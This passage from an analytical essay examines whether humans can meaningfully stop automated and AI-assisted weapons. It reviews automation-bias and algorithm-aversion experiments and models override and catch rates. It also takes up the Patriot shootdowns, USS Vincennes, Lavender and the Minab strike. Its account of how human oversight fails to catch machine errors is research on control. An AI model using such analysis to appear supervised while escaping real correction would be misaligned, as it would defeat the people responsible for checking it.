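Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put drivers on a test track in cars that steered and braked by themselves but required supervision. After 30 minutes of faultless driving, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not react. Of the 76 drivers in this situation, 21 (28 per cent) crashed with their eyes on the object. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some of those who crashed never took hold of the wheel.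 Only drivers who trusted the system highly crashed.

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column that ran under that title in The Straits Times, says almost 30 per cent of people "allowed" the car to crash, which implies that they considered stopping it and decided not to. Victor and colleagues suggest instead that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. If they are right, an operator needs a clear picture on the screen and also has to realise that the machine will not correct itself.

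*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment that is even closer to a stop control, because the driver had to cancel a wrong action by the machine. The car's emergency braking system braked for no reason. Drivers could override it by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to do so, although the researchers had described the system to half the group as a car's manual would. In a separate test, the automatic steering reached its limit in a bend, and none of the 32 kept the car out of the oncoming lane.

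Automation bias may have little to do with the 78 per cent failure rate, although the rate looks worse than any in the laboratory studies of advice. A driver whose car brakes suddenly may assume that there is a reason, or may not remember in the moment that the accelerator cancels the braking. The cause may not matter much for a stop control. An operator who has two seconds and has never used the button under pressure can fail to press it out of surprise as easily as out of misplaced trust.

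The test-track drivers had a strong motive to intervene, since they were in the car. Each faced a single failure after half an hour of faultless driving, so the experiment measures how people respond to the first error after a run of good performance. A crew with a reliable weapon would probably face the same situation.

### What raises and lowers the rates

People get worse at noticing a machine's failures after it has performed well for a long time. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 volunteers run a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than the others did.

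People who stop checking a machine because it has been right 500 times in a row also stop looking for signs that conditions have changed, such as a new type of enemy decoy or an airliner off its usual route.

The effect depended on workload. The volunteers in the 1993 study also had to steer the aircraft and manage its fuel. When the researchers had people only monitor the automation, they detected its failures efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. An operator who only has to watch one weapon might therefore monitor it well, at least for a while, but one who also has to answer the radio and track friendly aircraft probably would not.

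The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on a machine is weaker than often assumed. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily obscured aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. The Australian trainees had plenty of time and ignored the labels, which is consistent with the idea that haste increases reliance but does not prove it.

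Expertise offers limited protection against these errors. Professional airline pilots made errors of both commission and omission in simulator studies by the same group that tested the students. Some also falsely remembered afterwards that the instruments had confirmed a false alarm, so crews' own accounts of why they did not press the button may be unreliable. The cadets' results are more encouraging, but they come from a 12-minute survey on recognising aircraft shapes, which is a narrower skill than flying.

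People also get worse at detecting events during a long, uneventful watch, a separate problem called the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s while studying why British radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half-hour. Automation makes such watching more common. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises research in which people supervising automation struggled to stay alert even for short periods and needed time to regain awareness of their surroundings when something went wrong.

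Habit adds to this over weeks. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study that followed 20 volunteers for a month as they got to know cars with driver assistance. They paid less attention to driving as the month went on. With only 20 drivers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the study lasted much longer than any of the weapon experiments, which were too short to measure the effect of a six-hour watch or a six-month deployment.

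### When people reject good advice

There is also plenty of evidence of people trusting machines too little. Doctors are the best-known example. Prescribing software warns them about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, but a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. An override rate of 90 per cent may mean that doctors are careless or that the software gives too many warnings. But doctors who dismiss alerts all day also tend to dismiss important ones. A weapon that repeatedly prompted its operator to double-check harmless targets would encourage the operator to dismiss its warnings too.

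Seeing a machine make a mistake can make people less willing to rely on it, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in 2015 with forecasting tasks. Participants who had watched an algorithm make predictions were less likely to rely on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. The Australian trainees seem to have reacted similarly to the first wrong label, but the labels they were given were unreliable.

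Errors seem to affect trust more than successes do. If so, a crew's trust will not steadily match the machine's true reliability. It may rise slowly over a quiet month, then drop sharply after one false alarm, leading the crew to stop correct engagements for a while.

Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier trials, about the same as the civilians, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figure is probably inflated, because they counted everyone who did not switch to match correct advice, which seems to include people whose first answer already matched it. The advice was correct in only about half of those trials, so if every case counted were a true rejection, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. That is hard to believe of people who got 77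 per cent of their practice rounds right. The true rate of aversion in this experiment is unknown and could be much lower. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments had people stop a weapon that was about to fire. Most measured whether people revised an answer, so the results probably make a stop control look more effective than it would be. In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before they received the machine's. An operator on the loop sees the machine's label first and may never form an independent view. The aircraft survey also reminded participants of their first answer and asked them to confirm or change it, whereas a supervised weapon proceeds without a prompt unless the operator intervenes.

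The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any military would accept in a weapon it deployed. People find rare things harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same is true of machine errors, cadets who catch 92 per cent of the wrong answers in a survey would catch a smaller share on a ship where the system is wrong once a month.

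The other gap is that nearly all the data on weapons came from students, cadets and members of the public, and almost none from serving operators. A trained crew knows its system and has practised with it, so it could catch more of its errors. But the crew may also have spent months watching the system get things right, may be short of sleep, and will have to explain to superior officers why it stopped the defence, all of which could make it less likely to intervene. A crew that wrongly halts an air-defence system may let a missile through, whereas the volunteers lost nothing by rejecting good advice. No experiment has measured how often people would press the stop button knowing that a mistake could have that result.

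## What does an override rate show about human control?

An override rate depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its wrong proposals operators catch and how many correct ones they stop by mistake. If an army reports that its operators stop 3.4 per cent of the attacks their supervised weapon proposes, the figure could mean that the operators let almost any attack proceed or that the machine is almost always right.

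Let q be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-stop rate. As shares of all proposals:

override rate = qc + (1 − q)f

wrong attacks carried out = q(1 − c)

### Two units with the same override rate

Two units each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and each stops 34.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals stopped | 30 | 5 |
| Correct proposals stopped | 4 | 29 |
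| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-stop rate | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Wrong attacks carried out | 20 | 45 |

Unit B lets more than twice as many wrong attacks go ahead as the other unit, and most of its stops halt correct attacks. Someone who saw only the override rates could not tell the units apart.

The override rate is more informative if the army also knows how often the machine is wrong. If 50 proposals are wrong and a unit makes 34 stops, at least 16 wrong attacks go ahead, and all 50 could if every stop blocked a correct proposal. But if the machine were wrong only once in 1,000 proposals, a crew that stopped one in 1,000 might have caught every error.

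People who override an AI equally often can differ widely in how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their decisions are all correct if they reject only its wrong advice, but only a third are correct if they reject only its correct advice.

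A high override rate isn't proof of good control either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of all trials, made up of 20.8 per cent where the advice was correct and 9.7 per cent where it was wrong. They therefore rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and about 28 per cent of the correct advice. Depending on what the screen showed, they got between 61.8 and 66.9 per cent of decisions right, compared with the 75 per cent they would have got right by never overriding the model. The participants were ordinary car buyers, and a trained weapon crew might be much better at telling when its machine is wrong.

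Agreement with the machine is just as ambiguous. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that agreement alone doesn't show how the advice influenced the person. An operator who lets an attack proceed may have studied the video and agreed with the label, or been looking at another screen.

The override rate also does not count anything people did before they switched the weapon on. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) distinguishes "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", which they exercise as it happens. Suppose unit A's commander keeps the weapon away from a road that ambulances use, which cuts wrong proposals from 50 to 20 per 1,000. If the crew's catch rate and false-stop rate stay the same, its override rate falls from 3.4 to about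 1.6 per cent. People now have more influence over what the weapon attacks, but anyone watching only the override rate would think they had less.

### Breaking down the catch rate

Stopping a wrong attack requires all five steps in the table to succeed. If each step has its own probability of success, the catch rate (the share of wrong attacks stopped) is the product of the five probabilities, which are invented here.

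| Step | Probability | Catch rate if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | 0.90 | 32% |
| Time remains | 0.80 | 36% |
| The operator notices the proposal | 0.60 | 48% |
| The operator judges it correctly | 0.70 | 41% |
| The operator acts | 0.95 | 30% |

Multiplying the success rates of the five steps gives a catch rate of about 29 per cent, although no single step fails more than 40 per cent of the time. A perfect radio link would raise the catch rate only to about 32 per cent, because most wrong attacks get through for other reasons. With these numbers, an army would gain far more by helping operators notice wrong proposals than by buying a radio that nobody can jam.

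*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists similar conditions for human oversight of AI in general. The overseer must have the relevant information, detect it, interpret it correctly and have a feasible way to intervene at the time. The first condition isn't met if, for example, an operator can't recognise an ambulance because the camera shows only its bonnet. The table includes that condition under judging correctly.

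The 0.95 for acting may be too high. Gaube and colleagues count authority and willingness to act as part of an overseer's ability to intervene, and a junior operator may lack both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one covers only the cases that got through the earlier steps. But an army would probably measure the link on a test range and the operators in a simulator, and multiplying those separate figures assumes that the steps are independent. For example, it assumes that a broken link is no more likely when the operator is overloaded. In battle it probably is more likely, because a large attack can bring jamming, short deadlines and a crowded screen together.

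Suppose half of the wrong proposals arrive in quiet periods, when the link always works and the operator always has enough time and notices 90 per cent of them. The other half arrive during heavy attacks, when the probabilities of a working link, enough time and noticing the error are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, as in the table. If the probabilities for judging and acting stay the same, the crew catches about 60 per cent of errors in quiet periods and 10 per cent under attack, or 35 per cent overall. The simple product of 29 per cent is close to the true average, but an army that relied on either figure would badly overestimate how many errors its crews catch during a heavy attack.

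The product can also overstate how many errors the crew will catch if a strong link and enough time rarely occur together. A short drone flight has a strong link but leaves the crew little time, while a long one leaves plenty of time but may have a weak link.

### Fewer wrong attacks with less human control

Suppose an army replaces its targeting software. The old version made 50 errors per 1,000 proposals, and the crew caught 30 per cent of them. The new version makes 10, but the crew, which now rarely sees an error, catches only 10 per cent of them. Wrong attacks fall from 35 to 9 per 1,000 proposals, while the number the crew prevents falls from 15 to 1.

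Such a fall in the catch rate is plausible, since rare errors are easy to miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling data missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the items they were looking for when these made up one item in ten, and a smaller share when they were more common. The new software's errors are rarer than that, at one proposal in a hundred.

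The new weapon is safer for the people around it. Even without a crew, it would carry out 10 wrong attacks per 1,000, compared with the old weapon's 35. But the crew has much less influence over whom the weapon attacks by mistake. If the false-stop rate is 1 per cent, the crew also halts about ten correct attacks for every wrong one it prevents. A commander whose ship depends on the weapon for defence might reasonably ask whether to keep the stop control. Someone who thinks that a person should make decisions about killing would object regardless of the error rate.

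Mishra and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict on a car's price made the right decision 61.8 per cent of the time. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, were right 66.9 per cent of the time, but their catch rate was lower, at 35.4 per cent compared with 43.8 per cent. They agreed with the machine more often whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy because it was usually right. The evidence for the fall in the catch rate is weaker than for the rise in agreement with correct advice. How people handled wrong advice did not differ significantly across the four versions of the screen, though adding the separate verdicts did significantly reduce the catch rate, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent.

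Designers can also make a system safer by restricting what the overseer may do. *Don't blame me* (2026) calls this a dilemma, because the restrictions weaken the causal connection between the overseer's actions and any accident. In extreme cases, the overseer becomes a scapegoat for an accident they could not have prevented.

### Measuring the human's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to quantify how much the human contributes. It applies the model to a weapon that labels each object it detects as a target or not and leaves the final decision to a human.

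The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If p is the share of objects that the weapon ends up attacking, the entropy of the outcome is

H(Z) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here Z stands for whether the weapon attacks. If it attacks half of all objects, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If it attacks everything or nothing, the outcome is certain and the entropy is 0.

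Now suppose an observer can see the machine's label, Y, for each object. The label usually makes it easier to predict whether the weapon will attack. The uncertainty that remains is the conditional entropy, H(Z|Y). In the model, this remaining uncertainty comes only from the human, so the human's share of responsibility for the outcome is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is 0 per cent for an operator who always follows the machine and 100 per cent for one whose decisions are unrelated to its labels. Between these extremes, it doesn't rise in proportion to the override rate. Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets. If the operator reverses one label in ten in each half, the share is 47 per cent. If the operator reverses one in a hundred in each half, it is 8 per cent.

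The share measures how much influence the operator has, however badly they use it, because neither entropy depends on whether anyone was right. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent. If units A and B each also encountered 1,000 objects that the machine labelled harmless, and left them all alone, both would have a share of about 11 per cent, although unit A prevented six times as many wrong attacks.

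Douer and Meyer predict the human's share for a weapon that isn't yet in use by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. They rate the operator and the machine by sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from other objects. If the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes in the same way, the human's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and it is close to zero above three times. The operator has full authority to overrule the machine but seldom has a good reason to, so more authority would not help. An independent source of information might.

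The model gives a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same share. In both arrangements the operator sees the label and chooses whether to attack, and the only difference is whether the operator must act to allow the attack or to stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the distinction matters less than people commonly think, but they say explicitly that this leaves out time, so the model can't capture what happens when an operator doesn't get to every proposal. Suppose an operator never gets to 400 of 1,000 proposals, and 20 of those 400 are wrong. With a human on the loop, all 400 attacks go ahead, while requiring a human in the loop prevents the 20 wrong attacks along with the 380 correct ones.

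The model also assumes that no information is lost between the human and the machine, which rules out jamming. It assumes that their behaviour stays stable over time, which rules out fatigue, learning and new enemy decoys. Because entropy averages over every object, rare decisions have little effect on it. In the example with half of all objects labelled as targets, an operator who reverses one label in a thousand has a share of about 1 per cent, even if one of those reversals prevented an attack on an airliner.

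Real people don't always behave like the rational operator in the model. In an experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective. A red or green signal showed the machine's verdict. The model's predictions were close in most conditions, but not when students with hard-to-judge rectangles worked with an accurate machine. There the predicted human share was 12 per cent and the measured share was 46 per cent, because the students overestimated their own ability. Their extra influence made the results worse, with a combined sensitivity of 2.0 compared with 2.3 for the machine alone.

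Douer and Meyer use the model to argue that broad demands to keep a human in the loop are misleading, since a human with the final say may still contribute almost nothing. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a stop button as proof of control. But the human's share works better as a minimum condition for control than as a measure of it. If the share is zero, the human makes no difference to what the weapon attacks, but a high share may only mean that the operator often overrules the machine when it is right.

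### What a military would have to record

To estimate the catch rate, a military needs a record of every proposal, including those that nobody stopped. For each one it would have to store:

- the machine's label, and what was on the operator's screen at the time
- whether the link worked, and the last moment at which a stop command could have taken effect
- whether the operator looked at the proposal, what they decided and when
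- what the target really was

It would also help to know what the operator would have decided without the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes two ways to find this out in experiments. Researchers can record each person's first decision and look only at cases where it differed from the AI's advice, or compare people who had the advice with a control group. An operator on the loop may never form a first judgement, so an army would have to use the second method and show the same footage to other crews without the machine's labels.

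The army should keep a separate catch rate for each label. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives the example of a system that identifies friendly soldiers. Relying on "friendly" is different from relying on "unknown", because an unknown soldier may or may not be a friend. A single overall rate could hide the fact that a crew questions "friendly" labels but never "unknown" ones.

Interviews could provide some of the information that an override rate leaves out. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) proposes asking operators of military AI at which decision points they felt responsible, and what affected that feeling. The answers might reveal where operators had stopped making their own decisions, though people's memories of what they checked are unreliable.

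Even perfect records may contain too few errors to show how often a crew catches them. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 proposals, 10,000 proposals contain about ten errors. A crew that catches three has a measured catch rate of 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would require about 80 errors, or about 80,000 proposals, and the army would probably have changed the software by then.

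Investigators cannot calculate an override rate from a single disaster. For such cases, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes scoring how reasonable the operator's action was, given the information available at the time. Investigators usually know what the operator did but not what they believed, so the score compares the action with what a rational person would have done. Investigators still need a record of what was on the screen to calculate this score.

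The target's true identity is the hardest thing to record. Mishra and colleagues had three independent experts assess each car without seeing the AI's advice, but an army often can't inspect its targets. An attack may destroy the evidence or leave it behind enemy lines. When an operator stops an attack, the vehicle may drive off before anyone learns whether it was a missile launcher or a lorry.

The missing cases can distort the catch rate badly, and an army that investigates its mistakes less thoroughly will appear to have better operators. Suppose unit A's army confirms all 30 of the crew's correct stops but discovers only 5 of the 20 wrong attacks, because nobody reports the others. It would calculate a catch rate of 30 out of 35, or 86 per cent, when the true rate is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent.

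Reviewers can also repeat the operator's error. If they watch the same blurred video with the same label on it, automation bias may lead them to record a wrong attack as correct. They may also disagree about whether a man carrying a radio was a fighter, and better video might not settle the question. In an exercise, the army can plant errors and so know which proposals are wrong, but the crew knows that no real missile is coming.

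## What happened when military crews could overrule their systems?

Official inquiries have reconstructed a few wartime cases that ended badly. The best documented come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

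### How a Patriot crew could stop an attack

Patriot consists of a radar, a control cabin and missile launchers, all mounted on trucks. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement (a human on the loop).

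Operators had three override commands, according to Army documents cited by the news agency UPI (2003). One blocked automatic launches against a particular target, another ordered a cease-fire, and the third also destroyed missiles already on their way to the target. Although operators could stop an engagement, Hawley describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which they could influence how the software ran it.

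### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery detected it, and its crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply.

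The crew could hold fire or launch, and had about one minute to decide. They launched, and the missile killed both men on board.

The British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Its published summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists several contributory causes. The Tornado's transponder probably had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry also concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system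 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, and nobody faced discipline.

Published accounts disagree about the battery's mode. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, firing unless a human overrode them. The Ministry of Defence's summary says the crew launched the missile and had a minute to decide "whether to engage", which implies that the crew had to approve the shot. It also says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. The ministry's summary is better evidence about this battery because the investigators had witness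 statements. The crew probably approved the shot, although the summary never names the mode.

UPI reports that in a simulation presented in 1995, Patriot crews who waited 60 seconds before firing cut the risk of hitting friendly aircraft by 86 per cent without letting more hostile aircraft through. But the simulation involved aircraft straying from their routes. The crew in Kuwait thought a missile was coming at them, and waiting 60 seconds would have used up all the time they had.

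### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a US Central Command announcement reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

No public record shows what was on the battery's screen. The crew had the usual override commands but may not have been there to use them. UPI, citing The Washington Post, reported that they had taken cover from incoming artillery and left the system in automatic mode. No published inquiry confirms this. If the report is true, nobody could have stopped the battery from firing, although it officially had a human on the loop.

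The length of the engagement is also unknown. The battery never fired, and the evidence doesn't show whether it would have. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot who was glad about the result because Patriots had regularly been locking on to American jets.

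### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, this turned a weapon with a human on the loop into one with a human in the loop.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala. Patriot screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. There are two accounts of what happened next.

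According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

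In Hawley's account, the missile on the screen was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

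According to Central Command, people looked at a wrong label and approved the attack, whereas in Hawley's account the tactical director approved it without realising. Requiring approval offers little protection if the person giving it doesn't know what the command will do.

The crews could still have destroyed the missiles in flight, but they had very little time. According to UPI, White died six seconds after he radioed that he had seen two launches. Hawley reports that an Army board still recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, in its view, there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

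Six seconds is a minimum, since White may not have seen the launches immediately. Even so, the decision would have been much harder than the board's finding suggests. The tactical director would have had to realise that the launchers had fired, doubt a warning that two batteries had reported, and then give the destruct order.

Two matching reports can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because batteries with the same type of radar and the same software can make the same mistake. When that happens, the second report makes the crew more confident but gives them little new information.

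### "Trusting the system without question"

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture that emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Hawley investigated the shootdowns for the Army in 2004, after the general in charge of air-defence training asked why operators had shown an "absolute trust in automation".

Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training didn't cover this. He also quotes the Army's own inquiry, which criticised training in "rote drills" and judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

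Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But two other bodies reached similar conclusions. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software.

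Army training makes automation bias harder to identify in the shootdowns, because a crew member who has been taught to follow a label is obeying orders as well as trusting a machine. The laboratory volunteers who followed wrong advice had no such orders. The shootdowns are good evidence that crews can fail to question a wrong label, but weaker evidence about the psychological cause.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that Patriot units deployed expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required fast, largely automatic operation. Trust in the system would have made more sense in those conditions. But the Defense Science Board counted only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

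When real missiles are so rare, even a very accurate system can give more false warnings than real ones. If it mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would classify 99.975 per cent of friendly flights correctly. Over 41,000 flights, it would still give about ten false warnings alongside nine real ones.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. That was about one shootdown for every 20,000 coalition flights, but the rate per engagement matters more for judging how far a crew should trust a missile warning.

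After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

### USS Vincennes

Researchers often cite the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as the opposite example, in which people ignored a machine that was right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner.

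Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry for the US Navy had the system's data tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a transponder code consistent with a civilian flight. But the crew had told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The crew could not fire without the captain's approval. They could keep waiting or warn the aircraft by radio, which they did several times. The captain had less than four minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

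The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. An operator had probably picked up a military transponder signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner. Once the crew believed they were tracking an F-14, some of them misreported its altitude in ways that fit that belief. The inquiry suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of data had played a major role.

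The inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's height and recorded its transponder code, but it could not tell what type of aircraft it was, so the crew had to make that judgement. Because they had no identification from Aegis to reject, the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion. It is better evidence that people under attack can misread accurate data.

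The display may have contributed to the error. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and work out whether it was rising or falling. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces the error to the system's development. It argues that the US military tends to consult operators only when software is almost finished, and that confusing displays are one result.

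### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender early in the Gaza war to identify suspected Hamas fighters. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that the army had checked a sample and found about one in ten wrongly marked.

The officers could reject a name, and a strike required approval. But the sources said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) says that, according to the reporting, the officers often acted as a "rubber stamp".

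If this account is accurate, the check could catch very few errors, however carefully officers did it. It would exclude a woman the system had mistaken for a fighter, but not a male civilian who had a name similar to a fighter's or a phone that a fighter once used. An officer who approved targeting such a man after 20 seconds may have had no information suggesting the system was wrong.

Israel's military denied the central claim, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

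Both accounts could be partly true, since a database can rank people and officers can skip a check that the rules require. The officers had first-hand knowledge, but six people may not have seen how every unit worked. The military knows its own rules, but they are weak evidence of what people did under pressure. Neither account includes records of individual approvals, and there is no public inquiry like those on Patriot and the Vincennes. The 20-second figure is therefore an allegation from several insiders, not an established average.

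### Minab and the Chinese ship

On the first day of the Iran war in 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that the likely cause was outdated data in Maven, a command-and-control system from the software company Palantir that the US military uses to manage targets.

The available reporting doesn't establish what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they had or how much they relied on Maven. The United States struck 1,000 targets that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared the target list well before the war.

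Palantir has since changed Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The change suggests that old data was a problem, but it doesn't show that automation bias was one too. Planners using a paper list based on the same data could have bombed the same school. A reviewer would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph, to catch the error.

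The strike was part of the background to a congressional hearing in September on AI in warfare. One witness, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

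Two days later, CNN reported a near miss. During the war, the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East, believing it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war".

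Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias, but he acknowledges that CNN didn't report how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The analyst may have accepted a confident wrong answer, asked a bad question, or misread a correct answer. The account also depends on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, it includes a successful late stop, and the most useful detail for designing stop controls would be how somebody found the mistake.

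### Stanislav Petrov

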